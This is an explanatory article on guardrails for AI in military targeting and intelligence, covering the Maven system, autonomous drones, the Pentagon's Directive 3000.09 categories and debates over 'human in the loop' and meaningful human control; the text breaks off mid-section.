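# Guardrails on AI in National Security and the Principle of Supporting, Not Replacing, Human Workers

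## AI in national security and the kinds of guardrail placed on it

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, sort intelligence, defend computer networks, write routine papers and steer weapons. A guardrail is any limit on what such a system may do or any rule for how people must use it. Guardrails can include treaties, clauses in suppliers' contracts and trained staff who oversee the system. Many are based on a principle that officials often invoke, that software should support people who do sensitive work rather than replace them.

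Much depends on what the software can do without a person. A decision-support system ranks, predicts or recommends, while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most of the best-documented military systems of 2026 are decision support, although drones in Ukraine have moved closer to autonomy.

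### Current uses

The best-known system for identifying targets is the Maven Smart System. The US Department of Defense, which the present administration also calls the Department of War, owns it, and the software company Palantir develops it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, it began in April 2017 as an attempt to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google supplied the technology at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then built a much larger platform. In the company's public demonstrations, Maven draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. It puts yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and it proposes a weapon for each target.

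Maven draws its boxes with a statistical classifier. Engineers train the classifier on millions of images that people have labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match the human ones. For a new image, it gives each label a score, and whoever runs the system chooses the score above which a box appears. With a lower threshold, the classifier misses fewer missile launchers but boxes more lorries by mistake. Most of the buildings a classifier flags as military can be civilian even when its accuracy is high. In a hypothetical city where 100 of 10,000 buildings have a military use, a classifier that gets 95 per cent of each group right flags 95 military buildings and 495 civilian ones, so only about one flag in six is correct.

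Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports officials' claim that Maven helped to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours of the start of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign that opened on 28 February 2026. In September, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had since spoken of 13,000 targets in 38 days, and that a colleague of his said users had doubled from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. The Pentagon's own counts of targets struck do not show how many the software had identified correctly. At a congressional hearing covered by Military Times, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, asked how far the Pentagon collects data on accuracy at all.

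Intelligence agencies rely more on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. They can summarise, translate and draft fluently, but what they write may be false. Osiris, which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built and all 18 US intelligence agencies use, summarises large amounts of publicly available material. This account comes from an article in the trade outlet ExecutiveBiz that also promoted an intelligence conference, so it is better evidence of what the agencies intend than of how well the tools work. In the same article, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, promised that AI "coworkers" would help with drafting and editing but would not "do the thinking for our analyst". He also expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within ten years, and it is not obvious how the CIA would keep his promise under that arrangement.

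The Pentagon also uses the same technology for paperwork. GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models such as Gemini and ChatGPT, opened in December 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day, according to an official quoted in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Users praise it for memos, slides and award packages, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, but some officials worry about invented facts and leaks of sensitive information. Staff have also used the portal to build about 100,000 agents.

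An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. Given a goal, it takes an action such as a search or a command, receives the result and takes the next action until the task ends. A person can check a model's summary before relying on it, but an agent may act on a mistake before anyone can catch it. The case for letting agents act without approval is strongest in cyber defence, because an attack can continue while a person reviews the response. According to ExecutiveBiz's summary, the Congressional Research Service reported in July that agentic tools can detect an anomaly and counter it at once without a person. Searching for weaknesses is a less urgent use, and the AI company Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its model Mythos to find "zero-day" flaws, which the makers of the affected software do not yet know about. The US government gained access in April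 2026.

On the front in Ukraine, software now steers drones through the last part of their flight. The operator marks a target on the video feed, and the drone can then follow it to impact even after Russian jamming has cut the link, as El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* explains. The TFL-1, a module that the company The Fourth Law sells for various drones, works this way. Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology cluster, tested guidance systems from seven makers. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and complete the attack without further help from the pilot. První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026) reports that six makers passed and that the operator still decides whether to switch on the autonomous mode.

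Such a drone falls just short of the definition of an autonomous weapon system, because a person has selected the target. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator who guides a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target on its own. If that drone then struck what it found, it would meet the definition. The same expert thinks full autonomy is too risky for now, because a navigation error on a long flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, judges that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones does not exist yet but is plausible within a few years.

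On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to speed the adoption of drones and robots across all the services. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that a team named Project Agincourt is to prepare the command by 1 October 2027. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) adds that the department will test systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, and then expand the ones that work.

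### From sensor to strike, and from raw material to report

Armed forces divide the path to a strike in different ways, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. Satellites, drones, radars and listening posts collect data.
2. Classifiers mark objects in the images, work that used to occupy rooms full of analysts.
3. Analysts build a file on a candidate target: what it is, exactly where it stands, who uses it, whether it is on the no-strike list. Software merges the feeds and ranks the candidates.
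4. Planners match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Maven proposes the match.
5. A commander, usually with a lawyer's advice, approves or rejects the strike.
6. A crew or operator releases the weapon. On a target-locking drone, software flies the last stretch.
7. Analysts compare images from before and after to judge the damage, and classifiers can help.

Approval is formally a human step, but by then software has processed almost everything on the commander's screen. The pace of recommendations also matters. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon, said in March that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also reports that an Army corps used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. The two figures come from different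 settings, and nobody has claimed that 20 people ever faced 1,000 recommendations an hour, but if they did, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

An intelligence report starts with a question from a minister or commander. Collectors gather intercepts, images, agents' reports and published material, which software transcribes, translates and sorts by likely relevance. Analysts weigh what remains, draft a judgment with a stated degree of confidence and pass it to reviewers, who release it to readers. Language models are now used in both sorting and drafting. An adviser at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, said in ExecutiveBiz that the agency wants AI to sift tens of millions of items and also wants to automate the distribution of reports. Reviewers can see errors in a draft, but people may never see an item that the software ranked too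 low, and no later check will recover it. Finished intelligence also goes into target files.

### Five kinds of guardrail

Guardrails on these systems differ in who can remove them and in what happens when somebody ignores them.

| Kind | Who can change it | Means of enforcement | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | States jointly, for treaties; the legislature, for statutes | Courts, courts-martial, legislative oversight | Criminal punishment; the state's duty to make reparation |
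| Executive policy | The president or the official who issued it | Chain of command, reviews, inspectors general | Discipline or a halted programme; outsiders can seldom sue |
| Contract | Buyer and supplier, by agreement | Refusal of access, termination, lawsuits | Damages, or the end of the business relationship |
| Technical design | The developer and the office that controls the system | The system blocks the step | A bypass or malfunction that somebody has to notice |
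| Staffing and training | Commanders and whoever controls the budget | Inspections, certification, exercises | Often nothing until harm occurs |

Law is the hardest of these guardrails to change, and it applies to everyone in the state's forces. Executive policy is more detailed and much easier to undo. Examples include the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons and NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on AI in national security that replaced its 2024 predecessor on 5 June 2026. The planned drone command shows how law and policy interact. A new unified combatant command needs authority from Congress, but Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, under the project's memo of 30 November, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation.

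A contract binds only the parties to it. When Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon continued the work with Palantir, so Google's refusal limited only Google. Contractual limits of this kind were at issue in the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

Technical guardrails, such as Maven's blue outlines, work faster than the other kinds because they can stop an act before it happens. But the outlines depend on their data, and protect a hospital only if somebody has added it to the list and kept the entry current.

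Staffing is the easiest guardrail to lose without anyone having to defend a decision. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, which included a centre for analysis and training that federal law requires the Pentagon to operate. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that staff had left or moved to other work, funding for the data platform had ended and the senior steering committee had stopped meeting, according to Military Times. The legal duty to operate the centre was still in force. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told a hearing that the military now has limited ability to tell whether AI contributes to wrongful strikes on civilians.

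Two kinds of rule can apply to any of the five. A purpose limit forbids a use outright. A procedural condition allows the use if people take certain steps first, such as a test, a legal review or an officer's approval. Purpose limits are simpler to state, and disputes about them tend to be over definitions, such as whether a target-locking drone "selects" anything. The danger with procedural conditions is that people comply in form only. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

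### Three rules of the law of war, and a building

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, is the set of international rules on conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules bear on almost every question about AI and targeting. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets them out most fully. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, though it accepts versions of all three rules as binding.

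The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only fighters and military objectives. A building becomes a military objective when its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school can therefore become a military objective, and later stop being one, without any change visible on camera.

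Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Software can help estimate the harm, but judging whether it is excessive requires weighing lives against military advantage, and there is no common unit for comparing them. Commanders sometimes settle part of this question beforehand by deciding how much civilian harm they will accept. Feldstein said at the hearing that the machine then operates within a framework that people chose.

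Under the rules on precautions in attack, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. The duty to verify requires less checking when there is less time, because less is feasible.

In a hypothetical case to which all three rules apply, an officer is on night duty at a headquarters. The targeting software ranks a two-storey building first on its list and recommends striking it as an enemy command post, with a score of 0.91. The screen shows drone video of vehicles outside, a cluster of phone signals and an undated satellite image. The software proposes a bomb and estimates three civilian deaths. The officer has two minutes to approve or reject the strike.

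Distinction requires that the building be a command post tonight, and the score does not establish that. To judge proportionality, the officer has to know what the enemy would lose with this post, and the screen doesn't show that. Precautions require the officer to make whatever checks are possible in two minutes, and perhaps to reject the target if too few are possible. Outdated information is a realistic worry. On the first day of Epic Fury, a Tomahawk missile struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 168 people according to UN and Iranian officials. Military Times reports that the building was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. US investigators thought American forces had probably fired the missile. The Pentagon has not released their findings, and it is not known whether Maven played any part in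 choosing the target.

The reason the officer has only two minutes also matters. A commander can't lift the limit if the enemy is about to launch missiles from the building, but can if the limit exists because forty more recommendations are waiting.

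## Human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

Most writers on military AI would call the officer on night duty a "human in the loop". The phrase comes from control engineering, where a loop is a circuit in which a sensor sends readings to a controller, the controller moves a motor or a valve, and the sensor picks up the result. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied remotely operated machines, may have made one of the earliest drawings of such a circuit with a person in it. In writing about weapons, "the loop" has come to mean the whole sequence of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing.

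With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given step until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop it, perhaps because the radio link is down or events happen too fast. If the person falls asleep, a system with a human in the loop does not take the step, while a system with a human on the loop carries on and the human is then out of the loop.

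### The Pentagon's categories

The glossary of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines three categories, which commentators usually translate into loop terms. The directive itself does not use the word "loop".

| Category in the directive | Definition | Usual translation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Once activated, the weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | In the loop |
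| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but operators can step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable | On the loop |
| Autonomous | Once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Out of the loop |

A "specific target group" is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a type of target, such as one model of tank. So an operator selects the targets by telling a weapon to attack that formation, but not by telling it to attack any tank of that model.

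The translation works badly in several places. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, written for members of the US Congress, equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and includes "fire and forget" missiles among them. But a person is in the loop only for the launch of such a missile. Once it has left the aircraft, nobody approves anything and often nobody can call it back.

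Under the glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon can also automate the "timing of when to fire", provided that the operator keeps control over which targets it engages. For example, a gun is semi-autonomous if its operator marks a vehicle and the gun then waits for a clear shot and fires by itself. But no human is in the loop for the firing step, because nobody approves the moment of firing.

Supervised weapons cause a different problem. In loop language, "on" and "out of" are separate categories, but the directive classes supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. When the Pentagon issued the first version, *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, attributed the confusion to two ways of sorting weapons. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, sorted them by how much people are involved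 in selecting targets, while the Pentagon appeared to sort them by how much people can intervene. The post is only half right about the Pentagon, because the directive uses the power to intervene to separate supervised weapons from other autonomous ones, but separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target.

The directive's definitions also overlap. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is defined by what its users *intend*. A drone that can select its own targets, but that an army plans to use only against targets its operators choose, fits both definitions. In practice intention decides, because the directive's flow chart exempts a weapon from senior review if it is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system".

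### What the directive leaves out

The directive binds only the Department of Defense. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive does not cover the CIA, law enforcement or border control.

Inside the department, the directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (by laser or wire, for example), mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Some of these exclusions are unsurprising, such as that of unguided munitions, which do not select targets. The exclusion of mines is stranger, because a mine detonates when someone or something triggers it, without further human intervention, and would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon if the directive covered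 it.

Because of the cyber exclusion, an agent that detects a network intruder and immediately strikes back falls into none of the directive's categories, however much damage it does. Other rules may still limit it.

The last exclusion matters most for software that only recommends targets. A semi-autonomous weapon may contain software for "cuing potential targets to operators" and for prioritizing selected targets. When that software is inside an armed drone, the directive requires realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear feedback on what the system is doing. When a similar program ranks buildings on a computer at headquarters and a pilot later bombs one of them, the directive most likely does not apply to the program, because the computer is not a weapon system. This is uncertain because the glossary relies on the department's general dictionary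 for the meaning of "weapon system", and a lawyer could argue that the ranking software is part of whatever delivers the bomb.

If that argument succeeded, the software would have to meet the testing and interface rules. But a system in which an operator selects every target is semi-autonomous, and the directive exempts semi-autonomous systems from the senior review it requires for most autonomous weapons.

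### Ten levels and four functions

Even where the loop terms and the directive agree, a single loop is a coarse measure. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. In the wording that later writers mostly use, the computer

1. offers no help, so the person does everything;
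2. offers a complete set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves;
6. gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts;
7. acts, and then always informs the person;
8. acts, and informs the person only if asked;
9. acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it;
10. decides and acts without regard to the person.

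"Human in the loop" fits everything from level 2 to level 5. It covers both a planner who compares every available option and an officer who sees one option and a button to approve it. "Human on the loop" fits level 6, but the term doesn't specify how long a person has to veto an action, and ten minutes is a very different safeguard from two seconds. Level 7 could count as either on the loop or out of the loop. If the computer reports each shot as it fires, a person may be too late to stop the first but in time to prevent the second.

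The scale also treats a task as a single decision. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree.

In the night-duty officer's case, software and sensors acquire nearly all the information, and a classifier does most of the analysis. For the decision, the software suggests one building and one bomb and waits, which is level 4 or 5. A crew releases the weapon, so people still do most of the acting. The arrangement is almost the opposite for a Ukrainian pilot with a target-locking drone, who watches the video, identifies the vehicle and decides to attack it, after which the software flies the drone. Both the officer and the pilot are in the loop, but the officer depends on software to know what the building is, while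 the pilot depends on it only to hit the vehicle.

The everyday sense of "in the loop" adds to the confusion. Someone "kept in the loop" by a colleague receives information but is not usually expected to act on it. Wilson and colleagues contrast this with a control loop, in which instructions flow back to the machine. An officer who receives a copy of every strike report is in the loop in the everyday sense but has no control over the strikes.

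### Five hard cases

Most disputes about particular weapons arise because people have different decisions in mind. The decisions are what type of target to attack, which individual target to attack, when to fire, and whether to start the mission. The table shows who or what makes each decision in five cases.

| Case | Type of target | Individual target | Moment of firing | Start of the mission | Category in the directive |
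|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-seeking missile, locked on before launch | Person | Person | Person | Person | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Person | Software | Software | Person | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Person | Software | Software | Person | Autonomous |
| Drone that homes in its last seconds | Person | Person | Person | Person | Semi-autonomous |
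| Officer approving an AI-made target list | Person | Software proposes, person approves | Person | Person | Probably none |

A person starts the mission in every row, so all five systems can be said to have a human in the loop if that decision is enough. If a person must choose each individual target, the ship's gun and the radar hunter don't qualify, and the target list is doubtful.

A heat-seeking missile steers towards the hot exhaust of an aircraft. It is semi-autonomous because the pilot picks out one aircraft, waits until the seeker has locked on to it and then fires. If the missile follows a flare or a different aircraft after launch, the directive treats this as an "unintended engagement", meaning an attack on something the operator never meant to hit. The missile is still classed as semi-autonomous, rather than as a weapon that chooses its own targets, because it has malfunctioned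 or been decoyed.

Missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify, because the seeker has not yet detected a target when the crew fires. The glossary still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are ones an operator selected. The category therefore depends on the surroundings. A crew that fires such a missile at a lone warship in an empty sea has selected the target. But if the crew fires it into a busy strait in the hope that it finds a warship, the seeker selects the target, and the missile ought to count as autonomous.

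A ship's close-in gun is the last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, its radar finds and tracks an object, its software judges whether the object is a threat, and the gun fires unless someone stops it. That makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, with a human on the loop. The directive exempts such weapons from senior review when they defend a crewed ship against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and fire only at materiel, such as missiles. But a missile flying at the speed of sound covers two kilometres in about six seconds, and in that time a sailor can hardly check what the radar has found. The real decision comes earlier, when someone judges that no friendly aircraft is likely to come near and switches the gun to automatic.

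Loitering munitions, drones that circle an area until they find a target and then dive into it, exist in every category. In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan notes that Israel's Harpy could detect and attack radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, and he thinks it arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. That seems right, since "any radar that switches on in this area" is a type of target. Tan also describes earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, which were semi-autonomous because operators mostly piloted the munition and gave up control only for the final dive.

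Whether a drone counts as semi-autonomous or supervised can depend on policy. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and they can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, however, an operator still had to approve or abort each attack. An army could move such a drone from semi-autonomous to supervised by changing its procedures, without visibly changing the drone.

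Outsiders have trouble classifying weapons in combat for the same reason. In a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, experts described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that hunted convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Russia's V2U is a stronger candidate for full autonomy. Tan cites Ukrainian intelligence and other reports that it can find, select and attack targets without an operator. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a drone, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. They are inconsistent on this point, later writing that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

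A drone that homes in on its target by itself in its last seconds is easier to classify, because the glossary allows semi-autonomous weapons to use terminal guidance on to "selected targets". In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could still identify and prioritise targets and strike them after losing the signal. Tan uses the operation to show how blurred the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons has become. The drones count as semi-autonomous as long as "group" means particular aircraft parked on a particular airfield, but they would not if the operators had told them to attack any bomber they came across.

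An officer who must approve a target list before any strike is in the loop by definition. That definition applies only to the final approval, which comes after software has selected the buildings on the list. The officer's control also depends on what each approval covers. An officer who opens fifty files and approves each one has decided on fifty individual targets. If one signature covers all fifty, software alone may have selected any given building.

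### Update or overhaul

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. On 27 September the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, relaying a Washington Post report, wrote that the new version was not yet public (*미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*).

Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed some of the 2023 revision's new design and review requirements but objected to several changed definitions and to the ambiguity of key terms. The revision's glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so a program cannot count as one. The removal of "human" from the phrase "human operators", which appeared in a passage of the 2012 text quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, is therefore less alarming than it looked.

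Tan wants the Pentagon to keep its categories but define them more precisely, starting with "specific target group". He imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan finds the present wording unclear on whether the swarm may search the area and attack the tanks one by one. An answer can be inferred, since the swarm can no longer find "that formation" and has to look for tanks of the right kind in roughly the right place, which makes them a type of target again. But a commander should not have to work that out in the middle of a battle, and a few examples in the glossary would settle it.

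His other request is harder to meet with examples. Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out a series of steps and propose courses of action to commanders. Tan can't say where such agents would fit in the directive, and he accepts that a network of connected platforms would make any rule based on individual weapons harder to apply.

Bondar and Mande write that a drone strike in Ukraine now takes three to six people per drone, and that armies will be able to use drones by the thousand only if software merges the sensor feeds, assigns the targets and sends the drones. That software would decide what to strike. They propose defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in the software that commands it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

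Suppose a command program, with no person selecting targets, assigns one target to each of ten drones, and each drone attacks only that target. Each drone looks semi-autonomous on its own. But the current glossary requires a semi-autonomous weapon's targets to be selected by an operator, meaning a person, so the drones and the program together are already an autonomous weapon, provided that the program counts as part of the weapon system. Bondar and Mande partly concede this when they call the existing definition "functional, not physical". Their change is worth making because it would remove the doubt about where the weapon system ends, but it is closer to Tan's clarification than the title of Tan's article suggests.

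They also claim, much more broadly, that the directive would then cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include Maven, and perhaps a program that decides which unit receives ammunition. Their own definition would not cover Maven, because an officer intervenes before every strike it recommends. No definition based on selecting and engaging targets *without intervention* will cover software that recommends targets. Rules for such software would have to address what the officer sees and how much time the officer has.

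Bondar and Mande want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now and to put AI at the core of its command software, with systematic evaluation. The wider definition would bring that software under the directive's testing and accountability rules as its use spreads.

### A reassurance without content

In February 2021 a US Army colonel who worked on defences against drones said that Pentagon policy required a person "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". He was "simply wrong", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Defense One's *When May a Robot Kill?* (2023) quotes the analyst Greg Allen as saying that neither the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons nor any of its other policies requires this. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary*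 (2024) reports that officials promised at many panels that policy would always keep a human in the loop.

The standard in the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each engagement. The 2023 revision kept that wording, as CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted in its annotated copy. Some specialists still believe that approval is required. An article in War Room (2024), the online journal of the US Army War College, called a human in the loop for lethal decisions "current DoD policy", just after quoting Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks: "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." Hicks made a different claim, because a commander who launches a radar-hunting munition is responsible for what it hits without having approved any of its targets.

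Officials use "human in the loop" in more than one sense. Bloomberg reported in June that the US military had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it (NDTV ran the article as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). The doctrine describes today's "human in the loop" systems as those in which a person *initiates* actions, and it describes future systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. Under the usual definition a person only has to approve actions, so a program that proposes every strike and waits for approval has a human in the loop, but it might not under the doctrine's definition. The Pentagon replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" but did not explain which decisions are critical. It added that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, a more specific claim that an investigator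 could test.

Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for mentioning a person to make a system look safe without showing what the person does. They argue that decision systems contain no loop in the engineering sense, because the outcome does not routinely flow back to the many sources of the information. They also point to an incentive for humanwashing in European data-protection law, under which some rights apply only when a decision rests "solely" on automated processing. An organisation that can point to a person somewhere in the process may escape the corresponding duties, however little that person does.

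Their paper is a conceptual argument, mostly about civilian systems, and they do not count how often the phrase misleads. Their argument also fits some weapons better than others. A ship's gun has a loop, since the radar guides the gun and then tracks what happens, and a sailor can break the circuit. Software that produces a target list at headquarters is much closer to the systems they have in mind. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, makes the same criticism about such software. She argues that when Anthropic refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons, it seemed to suggest that the mere presence of a person who authorises the attack is the central safeguard.

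Some military writers would drop these terms. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, argued that "loop" language falsely implies continuous human oversight and that it may be time to abandon it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase used by technology companies, scholars and even the White House in its nuclear policy. Herecommends that the Pentagon instead adopt the standard of meaningful human control, which requires more than formal approval.

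Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) defends current practice. It argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in Operation Epic Fury, and that it is a mistake to think officers approved strikes solely on the software's recommendation. That may well be true, but having a human in the loop doesn't prove it, because an officer who studied each file for an hour and one who clicked through them would both qualify. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on the decision and what evidence shows it. A headquarters could provide some of that evidence by recording how many of the software's recommendations its officers reject, and why.

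## Appropriate human judgment and meaningful human control

The loop terms describe where a person stands in the sequence leading to an attack, but not how much the person must know or what the person must be able to change. Governments have argued about both for more than a decade. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", while campaigners and many other states want "meaningful human control". Britain and the Red Cross each use their own wording. In September 2026, diplomats in Geneva argued over whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment", because several thought the order changed what armies would have to do.

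### Four standards

The American phrase is the oldest, dating from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The directive requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators *can* exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force. A separate rule requires the people who use the weapons to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. The directive does not specify which level of judgment is appropriate for which weapon.

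The term "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the rule in Additional Protocol I that obliges states to review new weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to the group's 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons and notes that it was a central theme of the UN talks a year later. Almost everyone rejects a machine that uses force with no human control at all. Article 36 chose the word "meaningful" to also exclude a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding the situation. In later papers, the group asked for predictable technology, accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and somebody to hold accountable. It wanted people to have this control over each individual attack. Stop Killer Robots, the international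 coalition that campaigns for a treaty, also counts an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects in its setting as a key component of meaningful human control.

The British Ministry of Defence chose the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" in its 2022 policy on AI, for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits before launch. "Involvement" is a weak word because even filling in a form counts as involvement. British diplomats have been more specific in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a September session. They start from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to judge proportionality. Armed forces then apply that judgment through "measures of control" on the weapon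 or on how people use it.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy is closer to the American wording. It calls for appropriate levels of judgment and care, clear human responsibility, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The alliance includes both the United States and Belgium, which took opposite sides on a treaty in 2026, so its members may have been able to agree only on general wording.

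The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and aids victims of war, told the September session that people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It said the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. The ICRC derives the requirement to control effects from existing law.

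The ICRC also wants two limits that would apply regardless of human supervision. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering fighters. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targeting "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These rarely change status, whereas a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes.

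### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, published the best-known theory of meaningful human control in 2018. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. On that account, as Liu and Xu explain, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that recognises and responds to reasons. A driver thinking about dinner on a familiar road is still in control of the car because, unlike a sleepwalker, she would brake if a child ran out.

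The two philosophers let the "mechanism" include machines and organisations as well as a person's mind. They set two conditions.

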